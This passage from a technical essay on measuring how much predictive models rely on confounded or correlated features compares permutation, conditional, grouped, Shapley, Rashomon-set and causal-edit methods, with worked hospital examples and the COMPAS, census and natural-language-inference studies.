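The scores were tested on 10,000 simulated cases with four features. The true formula gave x1 and x2 equal importance, x3 less and x4 none. The correlation between x2 and x3 was 0.9. Neural networks, boosted trees and random forests predicted about equally well, with an R² of about 0.97. The table gives the square roots of the scores. The rows for the true formula follow from its coefficients.

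| Method | Model | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | True formula | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Permutation importance | Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Accumulated local effects | True formula | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
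| Accumulated local effects | Neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Accumulated local effects | Boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Accumulated local effects | Random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |

For the forest, permutation importance wrongly ranks x3 above x2. Its score for x3 is too high and its score for x2 is too low, so extrapolation can understate importance as well as exaggerate it. This fits Hooker and Mentch's explanation, because a forest that averages over the wrong corner mixes up the effects of the two features. Accumulated local effects gave the correct order for all three models. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on new data with independent features, the forest predicted much less accurately than the neural network.

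Neural networks did worse with less data. Zhu and Apley trained 100 of them on separate samples of 200 cases, in which two nearly equal features had similar effects on the outcome. Permutation importance was right on average but varied widely between networks. For one network, it gave the two features scores of 0.20 and 0.93, when the scores should have been almost equal. The most uneven pair of scores from accumulated local effects was 0.20 and 0.38.

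Borgonovo and colleagues judged scores of this type less favourably. In the ten-feature test, one of their two versions was far from the correct values. It squares the change within each group before adding, so the result depends on how narrow the groups are. The other version gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if there were no correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a feature's importance to fall when another feature carries the same information. Zhu and Apley would count it as a success because the five coefficients are equal. Zhu and Apley's standard is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether a predictor uses a proxy.

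### Reliance that never shows in use

Better extrapolation does not resolve every case. One example is the earlier predictor f = x1 − x2, where the two features are always equal, have variance 1 and are unrelated to the outcome. Its output is 0 for every real input, yet x1 has a permutation importance of 2 and a mean squared output change of 2.

A conditional redraw of x1 has to return the value of x2, which x1 already has, so nothing changes and both scores are 0. Accumulated local effects give 1 because each small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount, but even the smallest increase creates a combination that never occurs.

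Under the definition of functional reliance, f relies on both features because changing either one alone changes the output. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reliance matters.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that predictions for such combinations do not matter. If certain equations hold throughout the data, many different formulas give the same outputs on all real cases. Here x1 = x2, so adding any multiple of x1 − x2 to a predictor does not change its outputs on real cases. The formulas x1, x2, (x1 + x2)/2 and x1 + 5·(x1 − x2) therefore all give the same outputs on those cases, yet shuffling x2 produces mean squared output changes of 0, 2, 0.5 and 50, respectively. On this view, these numbers reflect only the choice of formula, and all four formulas should have the same explanation.

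Frye and colleagues also argue that shuffled inputs are a poor way to study a model's formula, even for people who care about the formula. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features that normally agree with each other. In 1% of the cases, the first five features disagreed with the rest, and a model trained to detect these outliers did so perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. Shapley values based on independent redraws failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when they had more. Conditional redraws led to far fewer errors. The errors came from the choice of inputs, because independent redraws break the agreement between features and turn ordinary cases into outliers, which the model correctly flagged.

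This argument assumes that the equations relating the inputs in the records will still hold when the model is used. That is a safe assumption for the telescope as long as the same software calculates the density from the other measurements, but it is much less safe for two features linked only by a common cause.

Zhu and Apley argue that such reliance does matter, because someone may later control the features separately. They consider two features with equal weights and a strong negative correlation, whose effects nearly cancel in the data, as they do in x1 − x2. Low importance scores for both features would mislead anyone who later changed just one. This argument assumes that the correlation could weaken while the predictor is still in use.

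The main worry about a confounded feature is that combinations absent from the training data may occur later. Smokers can start wearing gloves, and a hospital can reassign its wards, without any change in the disease. Suppose a hospital's records contain the same measurement from two systems, and one system is recalibrated so that its values rise by 2. The output of a model that computes x1 − x2 then moves by 2 for every patient, although there was no sign in the earlier records that it could. Training can produce such terms by accident. The fitted model that Ewald and colleagues describe contained 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 for two nearly identical features, and the mean squared change in that term from shuffling either feature would be about 0.26.

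The argument is a good reason to take the dependence seriously, but not to treat the score of 2 as a forecast. A shuffle makes the two features independent, and real changes are usually smaller. If the correlation in a new population were r and the variances stayed at 1, the mean squared output of x1 − x2 would be 2·(1 − r), which is only 0.1 when r is 0.95. An analyst who expects a particular change, such as a new way of scoring wards, will learn more from applying that change to the model's inputs than from a shuffle.

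The two sides therefore disagree about which inputs the predictor will receive, which cannot be determined from the formula or the old records. For a confounded feature, it is usually more realistic to expect combinations that are absent from those records, because no mechanism forces the feature to stay correlated with the others.

### What an analyst can check

An analyst can find out how much an importance score depends on unlikely inputs. The simplest way is to check for overlap, meaning whether the records contain similar values of the feature at different values of its correlates. In the hospital data, 0.3% of recorded ward scores are more than three standard deviations from the score that the patient's blood value predicts, compared with 33% after a shuffle. The analyst can calculate the output change separately for shuffled cases inside and outside this range. A clear change inside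 it shows that the model relies on the feature at combinations that patients have. If the output changes only outside it, the result matters only if such combinations may occur later.

Overlap is hard to judge one pair at a time when there are many features. The analyst can instead estimate how densely recorded cases surround each redrawn point, for example by measuring its distance to the nearest training cases and comparing that with the same distance for real held-out cases. TRIP is a version of this check for forests, and both have the weakness that distances become uninformative when there are very many features.

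Borgonovo and colleagues also plot the distribution of predictions before and after the redraw. For the housing regression, ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme predictions, which restricted redraws removed. These plots make wild extrapolation easy to spot, but they can miss a forest's errors because its predictions stay within the range of recorded outcomes. For neural networks, the analyst can train several from different starting weights and check whether their predictions disagree more at the redrawn points than at real ones.

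Restricted and unrestricted redraws measure different things, so comparing them is informative only if the analyst allows for that difference. In bicycle-rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high in importance when they shuffled its values in a trained forest, but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled values. Extrapolation could explain this, but so could other features that carry the same information as temperature. Error-based scores can disagree for the same reason. The predictor x2 has an ordinary importance of 1.8 and a conditional importance of 0, although it is linear and extrapolates without trouble.

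A fairer comparison divides the mean squared change in the output by the mean squared change in the feature. For the predictor x2, an ordinary shuffle gives 2/2 and a conditional redraw gives 0.38/0.38, so both ratios are 1. Any linear predictor gives equal ratios. If the ordinary shuffle's ratio is much larger, the output responds more strongly to the feature away from the data than near it, as in the corners of Hooker and Mentch's forests. A sound but curved predictor can also give unequal ratios, because a shuffle moves the feature further. Unequal ratios are therefore a reason to look at the individual cases.

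The restricted redraw needs checking too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that keeping inputs realistic requires an additional model, which somebody has to validate. In the housing regression, one restricted method reduced the importance of ZN from 220 to 0.72, but a second, based on knockoffs, gave 54. When two features are exact copies, the comparison is impossible, because a restricted redraw leaves the feature unchanged and both parts of its ratio are zero. The analyst then has to ask the people who collect the data whether the copies could ever differ.

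## Reliance spread over several correlated features

When several features carry the same information, a model can use a little of each. Shuffling one of them leaves the others intact, so the rise in error understates how much the model depends on the shared information. In the running example, the predictor (x1 + x2)/2 has a permutation importance of 0.55 for the blood value and 0.45 for the ward score. Shuffling the two together raises the error from 0.15 to 2.05, an importance of 1.9.

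| Predictor | Shuffling x1 alone | Shuffling x2 alone | Shuffling both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 1.46 | 0 | 2.54 |

Testing one feature at a time can miss a model's reliance on information shared by several features. Suppose the hospital's records contain ten identical columns of ward scores, and a model predicts with their average alone. Each column has a permutation importance of exactly zero. Shuffling one column adds noise to the prediction, which increases the error, but it also lowers the weight on the patient's own ward score from 1 to 0.9, the best weight for a model that has only ward scores, which reduces the error by the same amount. The mean squared output change is only 0.02 for each column shuffled alone. Shuffling all ten together gives a mean squared output change of 2 and a permutation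 importance of 1.8.

Ordinary training can spread reliance in this way. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes an experiment with models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The outcome depended only on a feature x, and the correlation between x and a second feature z ranged from near zero to perfect. As the correlation increased, the importance of the pair stayed constant, but z's share of it rose from almost nothing to half.

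### Shuffling a group of features

To test a group, the tester moves its columns as a block, so that each case receives all the group's values from one other case. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the definition. Let G be the group, X−G the other features, and X′G the group's values from an independent case. Then

group permutation importance of G = E[L(Y, f(X′G, X−G))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

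Fisher and colleagues prove that, for a linear predictor with squared loss, the single-feature formula extends to a group of features if the group's whole contribution to the prediction replaces the single feature's term. If the model predicts the average of x1 and x2, the two features together contribute the entire prediction, so their joint importance is 2 · Cov(Y, (x1 + x2)/2) = 1.9.

Shuffling the blood values and the ward scores in two different orders, instead of keeping the rows together, would lower the importance from 1.9 to 1.45, because the errors from the two columns would no longer tend to have the same sign. A joint shuffle also creates no unusual combinations within the group, although it can still create them between the group and the remaining features.

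A group's importance can also be lower than that of its members. The earlier predictor x1 − x2 is an example when the two features are identical, have variance 1 and are unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling either feature alone gives an importance of 2, but shuffling both together gives 0 because their difference stays at zero.

### Choosing the group

The table shows why the choice of group needs care. The predictor x1 ignores the ward score and the predictor x2 uses only the ward score, but their joint scores are 2 and 1.8. A high joint score shows that a model relies on at least one of the two features, but not whether it relies on the confounded one.

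An auditor worried that the model relies on the ward should therefore group the columns that identify the ward, such as the ward score, the floor number and the serial number of the ward's equipment, and leave the blood value out. Indicator columns for a single categorical variable belong in one group for the same reason.

Another approach is to form groups from the correlations. Fisher and colleagues mention earlier work that moved features predictive of the tested feature into its group. This makes the groups closer to independent, which reduces extrapolation. But in the hospital case it would group the blood value with the ward score, since correlations cannot distinguish a confounded feature from the one it stands in for. Correlations can help identify which features to examine, but someone who knows how the hospital collected the data has to decide which of them are legitimate.

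### How Shapley averaging divides the shared part

Shapley values avoid the need to choose a group by averaging each feature's effect on the error over all orders in which the tester could shuffle the features. For the model that averages x1 and x2, shuffling the ward score alone raises the error by 0.45. If the blood value is already shuffled, adding the ward score to the shuffled block raises the error by a further 1.35. The ward score's Shapley value is the mean of these two increases, 0.9. The same calculation gives the blood value 1.0, and the two Shapley values add up to the joint importance of 1.9.

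With the ten identical columns, each column gets 0.18, a tenth of 1.8. This is better than the zero from separate shuffles, but anyone who ranks the columns or discards those below a threshold may still overlook the model's large dependence on the ward score, so the scores of related columns need to be added up.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat splitting credit between correlated features as a fault. They argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor looks important. Their test removes one of the two scores and compares the other with the score the merged feature would get. A method that divides the credit equally can fail this test even if the total is right, because the test discards one half of the credit instead of adding the two halves together.

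Shapley averaging can also describe the data instead of a trained model, and it then credits features that a good model has no use for. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, start from the lowest error that any predictor could reach with a given set of features. They compare three ways to score a feature by how much it lowers this error: on its own, after all the other features, or averaged over all orders. In the hospital, these give:

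| Feature | On its own | After the other feature | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood value | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Ward score | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |

The ward score gets 0.405 even though the best predictor ignores it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not consider this an error, because a proxy carries shared information. They recommend Shapley averaging when several measurements record the same thing and the analyst wants to divide credit among them. An auditor of a model needs values computed from that model's own responses, though the earlier dispute about how to draw the missing features still applies.

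### The range across equally good models

All these scores describe either one trained model or the data. A hospital that retrains its model every year may also want to know how much the next model could rely on the ward score.

Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, distinguishes three kinds of importance: in the population, in a class of models, and in one fitted model. A feature's importance in a fitted model does not depend on whether other features could replace it, because replacing it would produce a different model. Dorador therefore defends ordinary shuffling against the criticism that it ignores correlations. The defence is sound for questions about one feature's role in one model. With the ten ward columns, however, shuffling one column may reveal little about the model's reliance on the information they share.

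Fisher and colleagues choose a class of models, such as all linear predictors, and a reference model. Their Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Model reliance is the ratio of a model's error after shuffling a feature to its error before, and model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

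In the hospital, the best linear predictor is x1, with an error of 0.10. Among linear predictors with errors up to 0.11, reliance on the ward score ranges from about 1 (no reliance) to 1.82, the value for 0.776·x1 + 0.224·x2. Among those with errors up to 0.15, the maximum is 4, the value for the average of the two features.

A stronger correlation widens the range, because weight can move between the features with less loss of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, some linear predictors with an error of 0.11 have a reliance of 10 on the ward score. The limits are still useful. If the upper limit is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower limit is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on it.

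Finding the limits requires searching the whole class of models. Fisher and colleagues give workable methods for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to reference cases. They describe the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

### The recidivism analysis

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics suspected that it relied on proxies for race. Fisher and colleagues could not run the program to test it on shuffled inputs, but they had its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They asked how much a model that accurately imitated those scores could rely on race and sex.

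They used the records of 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They called age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible". They tested the features in each group jointly. They used 500 records to set up a class of kernel regressions and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The tolerance ε was 10% of the cross-validated error.

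| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% interval allowing for sampling error | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Error after refitting without the group, relative to the full model | 0.94 | 1.87 |

Among models in the class whose error was within the tolerance, shuffling race and sex raised error by at most 56%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex played anywhere from no role to a modest one in the scores, and mattered less than the admissible features.

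Applying this to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that the class contains an accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unrecorded proxies. Nobody can check this without access to the program. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations that used linear models for increasingly curved outcomes. The intervals contained the true reliance under moderate curvature but missed it too often under stronger curvature, and larger samples generally made the problem worse.

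The result also depends on how the features are grouped. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of prior offences can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race, because police arrest some groups disproportionately. They classed it as admissible, so any reliance on race through prior offences counts as reliance on the admissible features. The low range for race and sex therefore doesn't rule out considerable reliance on a racial proxy.

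### How retraining can change the answer

A test result for one model may not hold for the next version, even if the data and the accuracy hardly change. Suppose the hospital has plentiful data and fits a linear model by least squares. The fitted model is x1, and every test correctly shows no reliance on the ward score. The next year, an engineer adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, a common safeguard against overfitting. The new model is 0.725·x1 + 0.225·x2. Its error is 0.115 instead of 0.10, but shuffling the ward scores now nearly doubles that error.

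The penalty favours this solution because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The hospital could not tell from the accuracy figures that its model would now make errors if someone changed the hospital's ward scoring. A different training sample or random starting point can shift reliance similarly.

Feature rankings can change greatly when they are based on many near-optimal models instead of the single best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by the effect of leaving each one out, once using only the best tree and once using at least 10,000 good trees. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (−1 for opposite orders, 1 for identical ones), was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on the anneal data set and −0.22 on the bank data set. Using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised it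 to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, respectively.

Near-optimal models can also use a feature's neighbour in its place. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a simulation in which the true signals were features 0, 100, 200, ..., 1000. Most of the features that appeared often in good models were true signals, but feature 599 appeared instead of 600. The two received similar importance scores, which suggests that they were nearly interchangeable.

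Reliance does not always vary so much. In one task in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which collects good models from several model classes, the permutation scores agreed across the models. A comparison set of decision trees for the same task included some that predicted worse than a constant, and some of its permutation scores were negative. An analyst should therefore check that every model in the set is accurate enough to use before interpreting the width of the range.

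### Refitting without a feature

Refitting without a feature compares two models, so Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, a property of the training method. Suppose the hospital's model averages the two features and has an error of 0.15. Refitting by least squares without the ward score gives an error of 0.10, so the hospital can do without the ward score and has a good reason to remove it. But refitting does not show that shuffling ward scores would quadruple the error of the model now in use.

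Like shuffling one feature, refitting without it can miss reliance spread over several correlated features. If there are ten identical ward columns, deleting any one of them changes nothing, because the learner can shift its weight to the other nine. Like conditional redrawing, refitting measures only what the feature adds to the rest. The analyst has to delete the whole group to test the information its features share.

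A feature's measured importance also depends on which other features the analyst has. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, measured the range of permutation importance across good models of loan default. When the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its importance was clearly above zero. As they added more features, its range came to include zero, but an external estimate of the borrower's risk stayed important.

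Donnelly and colleagues also bound the importance that a feature would have if the analyst could observe everything relevant. They imagine fixing the unobserved variables at each of their possible values, which turns the ideal predictor into a set of functions of the observed features alone. If every function's error on the observed data is below some limit, all the functions belong to a large enough Rashomon set, and the bounds come from the range of importance across that set. The analyst has to set the limit, which means judging how much the data leave out.

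A model trained without a sensitive feature may still rely on it through correlated features. To measure this, Dorador proposes systemic importance, which shuffles a feature, moves each correlated feature by the same change multiplied by their correlation, and measures the change in the model's output. A linear model predicted the debt-to-income ratios of 2,380 mortgage applicants in Boston without using race, but race still received 1.11% of the total systemic importance, or 4.19% with absolute instead of squared changes. In a German credit data set, sex and marital status received only 0.01% for a sparse model that excluded them.

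The measure cannot establish hidden reliance on race, which is how Dorador interprets the mortgage result. It gives the ward score about 45% of the total for the hospital predictor x1, even though x1 ignores the ward score and is the best possible predictor. Any feature correlated with a useful one gets credit, whether or not the model uses the useful one as a stand-in for it. The measure does show how predictions would tend to differ between groups of people, which matters for fairness but is distinct from reliance.

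### Averaging models or averaging scores

If retrained models disagree, an analyst can average their importance scores, or average their predictions and measure feature importance in the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo et al., 2026) shows that averaging predictions is usually better for learning about the population, because it reduces the prediction error that biases each model's scores. Averaging the scores reduces random variation but leaves this bias.

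Paillard and colleagues tested this on blood samples from 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, predicting body mass index from 50 proteins selected out of 2,922. Ten boosted-tree models had an average R² of 0.54, and their combined prediction reached 0.62. Refitting scores from the combined model clearly identified IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass. When they averaged the separate models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

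For permutation importance, they argue that the choice matters much less, because the same model's prediction error appears both before and after the shuffle and cancels. The error does not fully cancel when features are strongly correlated. The two fitted models from earlier, 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 1.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, each give the ward score an importance of 0.018, but their average prediction is x1, which gives it an importance of 0. The features in the three main benchmarks of Paillard and colleagues were independent or had a correlation of 0.3, so this effect is small there.

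More accurate predictions do not guarantee more accurate importance scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to predict from tables of data, with three kinds of boosted trees in 48 simulated settings. For outcomes that depended only on interactions, the foundation models predicted better on average. But with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs of features, refitting scores identified the informative features less well with the foundation models than with the trees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two foundation models scored 0.67 and 0.57, while the trees averaged 0.75.

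Combining models before testing them suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the population. It can mislead an auditor, because the average of the two fitted models does not depend on the ward score even though each model does. If the hospital runs only one of the models, the auditor has to test that model and each retrained version that replaces it.

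## Editing the feature in the text, image or person

The tests so far require the suspected feature to be one of the predictor's inputs or a block of them, but many confounded features are neither. For example, a text classifier has no single input for whether a sentence contains a negation, a chest X-ray has no pixel that records which hospital took it, and a model that scores chatbot answers has no input for their length.

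A tester can still change such a feature with an object edit, which alters the text, image or person that the inputs come from. The tester makes versions that should differ only in the feature, such as images of the same chest in the style of each hospital's scanner, runs the predictor on each version as usual, and compares the outputs.

### Inputs that depend on one another

An object edit also changes any other input that depends on the edited feature, whereas an input intervention does not. If a patient gains weight, the body mass index in the file rises as well.

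In the running example, suppose the hospital assigns patients to wards according to their blood values. The ward score is 0.9 times the blood value plus an unrelated amount with variance 0.19 for everything else that affects the assignment. The records look the same as before, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. But if a patient's blood value rises by one unit before admission, the expected ward score now rises by 0.9. The expected output of the predictor x2 also rises by 0.9, although the blood value is not one of its inputs.

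The table shows how each predictor's output changes when the blood value rises by one unit, first in the file alone and then in the patient. It adds a fifth predictor, x2 − 0.9·x1.

| Predictor | Blood value changed in the file | Additional change through the ward score | Blood value changed in the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
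| x1 + 0.3·x2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| x2 − 0.9·x1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second and fifth rows show that neither test can replace the other. The predictor x2 does not functionally rely on the blood value, but its output changes when the patient's blood changes. The fifth predictor relies on the blood value, but its output stays the same when the patient's blood changes because the two effects cancel.

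In the original hospital, where severity drives both numbers, a drug that changed the blood value without changing severity would not change the ward score. The last column would then equal the first, and the output of the predictor x2 would not change. If the ward instead affected the blood, through its food or treatment, moving a patient to another ward would change the output of the predictor x1, even though x1 ignores the ward score. All three hospitals could have identical records and predictors, so interpreting an object edit requires knowing what affects what in the world, whereas an input intervention requires only the program.

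### Direct and total influence

A tester can often edit a text or an image directly and let the software recompute the inputs, but with a person, the tester usually has to calculate what the other inputs would have been if the feature had been different. In *CAFÉ* (2025, revised 2026), Mazhar and Galhotra describe a way to do this from an assumed causal graph. They designed it to test "unlearning", which means removing a feature's influence from a model that already uses it.

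The tester picks two values for the feature, θ0 and θ1. For each case,

direct influence = f(feature set to θ1, all else frozen) − f(feature set to θ0, all else frozen),

total influence = f(feature set to θ1, downstream inputs updated) − f(feature set to θ0, downstream inputs updated).

The downstream inputs are those the feature affects in the graph, directly or through other inputs. Inputs related to the feature only through a common cause keep their values. A third measure, channel influence, updates only the inputs along one path of arrows and subtracts the direct influence. To summarise a model, Mazhar and Galhotra average the absolute value of the total influence over the cases.

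Updating the inputs takes three steps:

1. From recorded data, fit a formula that predicts each downstream input from its causes in the graph.
2. For each case, find how far the recorded value lies from the formula's prediction. This residual stands for whatever is particular to that case.
3. Set the feature, recalculate the downstream inputs in the order of the arrows, and add each residual back.

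Suppose a patient has a blood value of 1 and a ward score of 1.2. The formula predicts a ward score of 0.9, so the residual is 0.3. By default, the method compares the 10th and 90th percentiles of a continuous feature, here −1.28 and 1.28. The updated ward scores are about −0.85 and 1.45. For the predictor x2, the blood value therefore has a total influence of about 2.3 and a direct influence of 0.

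Mazhar and Galhotra tested the method on data generated from two published causal networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. They trained neural networks on the data and applied four unlearning methods, which gave them 60 models per causal network in which the feature still had some influence. Their method detected this influence in every one and raised no false alarms on 15 control models that received neither the feature nor anything downstream of it.

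The simplest unlearning method was to retrain without the feature's column. This left 84% of the original influence in the insurance models and 93% in the monitoring models, because other inputs carried it. Permutation importance, conditional permutation importance and Shapley values were all exactly zero for these models. Mazhar and Galhotra count this as a failure of those tests, but the tests measure reliance on the column itself, which the models never receive, so zero is correct. It would still mislead a lender whose policy forbids predictions that change when an applicant moves house. In Mazhar and Galhotra's example, such a lender removes location from its model but keeps commuting distance, so a move can still change the prediction.

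The method's perfect score also depends on having the true graph. The same graph defined the correct answers, and a deterministic control model that ignores the feature and everything downstream of it in the graph must score exactly zero. Adding a false arrow from the feature to an input that the control models used made the method flag 93% of the insurance controls and 80% of the monitoring controls. Deleting the arrow to the feature's most influential effect did not make the method miss any of the 60 models, but only because other paths remained. If the graph omits every path, the method cannot find the influence.

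The assumed causal graph matters most with real people. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model to predict income from US census records, then retrained it without the sex column. They estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained, largely through a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. The estimate assumes that demographic traits come before family status in the causal order. That is plausible, but no data set contains the same person with a different sex to check the size of the effect.

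A test on chest X-rays came closer to a true object edit. Mazhar and Galhotra trained image models on 2,000 small X-rays to predict infiltration, a sign of lung disease. A program created matched pairs by rendering the same anatomy in the style of two hospitals' scanners. Switching the hospital changed the untreated model's output by 0.2189 on average. After Mazhar and Galhotra removed the hospital label from the inputs, the change was still 0.0370, because the scanner's style reached the model through the image.

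In another version, the hospital and the scanner style only shared a common cause, so switching the hospital had no effect on the image and the measured influence was 0. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital from the model's internal representation better than chance (0.724 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A model can therefore contain information about the hospital even when the hospital has no causal effect on its output. The matched pairs were exact because the scanner styles were artificial, and real differences between hospitals would be harder to reproduce.

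### Finding and testing shortcuts in text

Mazhar and Galhotra leave text as an open problem because it is hard to specify what else should change when one attribute of a text does. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model rewrite the text and then check that the suspected pattern is gone and the correct label is unchanged.

The main task is natural language inference. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). People wrote many of the hypotheses to fit an assigned label, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to add a word like "never". The instruction to contradict then causes both the word and the label, which makes the word a confounded feature.

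The procedure finds candidate patterns by correlation and then tests them by editing:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
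3. A statistical test looks for patterns associated with a label, and a second test on held-out examples has to confirm each association. After removing overlapping patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best on strength, frequency and precision.
4. For each trained classifier, they look at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and check whether the classifier still favours the associated label.
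5. GPT-4o rewrites examples that contain the pattern and have the associated label, removing the pattern while preserving the label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the new label without seeing the old one. Rejected rewrites go back for another attempt.
6. The classifier processes the original and the rewrite. A pattern passes if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

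Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers three times each. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The changes are averages over the three BERT runs.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Moved BERT | Moved RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
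| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Overlap above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
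| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

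All ten patterns were correlated with a label and passed the fourth step for both classifiers, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. A pattern's correlation with a label, or even with a classifier's mistakes, was therefore not enough to establish that removing the pattern would change the output.

The last row had the highest odds ratio but failed for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it because the result for BERT is inconclusive. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation did, but this pattern had only 27 edited pairs and negation had 421. By Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. About 120 pairs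 would have given it an 80% chance at the 1% level.

The three patterns that shifted only BERT's probabilities are more informative. RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on average on the same edited sentences.

HANS, a separate test set, supports the findings on shared words without using edits. It includes pairs in which the premise and hypothesis share many words but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. On one group of these, BERT was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for RoBERTa.

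Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. For BERT, the most successful method raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. Another method, which retrained only the last layer, reduced BERT's average response to the edits by 62%, but BERT's accuracy on the hardest combination of label and negation fell from 62% to 38%. A smaller response to an edit therefore does not by itself show that a model has improved.

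### What else an edit changes

No rewriter can change one attribute of a sentence and leave everything else unchanged. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's examples, the premise says both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The rewrite says the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". It also deletes "all" twice from the premise and joins two clauses differently.

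The code counts this edit as removing negation because "cannot" is not on its list of negation words, but the sentence is still negative. The edit tests whether the classifier depends on the listed words, so a classifier that responds to negation in any form could pass.

The same rewrite removes four of the ten patterns at once. This is hard to avoid, since any pair with the pattern in the table's last row also has a negation in its hypothesis. By default, GPT-4o tries to remove every pattern it finds in a pair, and the whole change in output is attributed to each pattern that disappears. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured change as an upper bound on each pattern's contribution. It is an upper bound only if the patterns push the output in the same direction. If one raises the probability and another lowers it, removing both can change the output less than removing either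 one alone.

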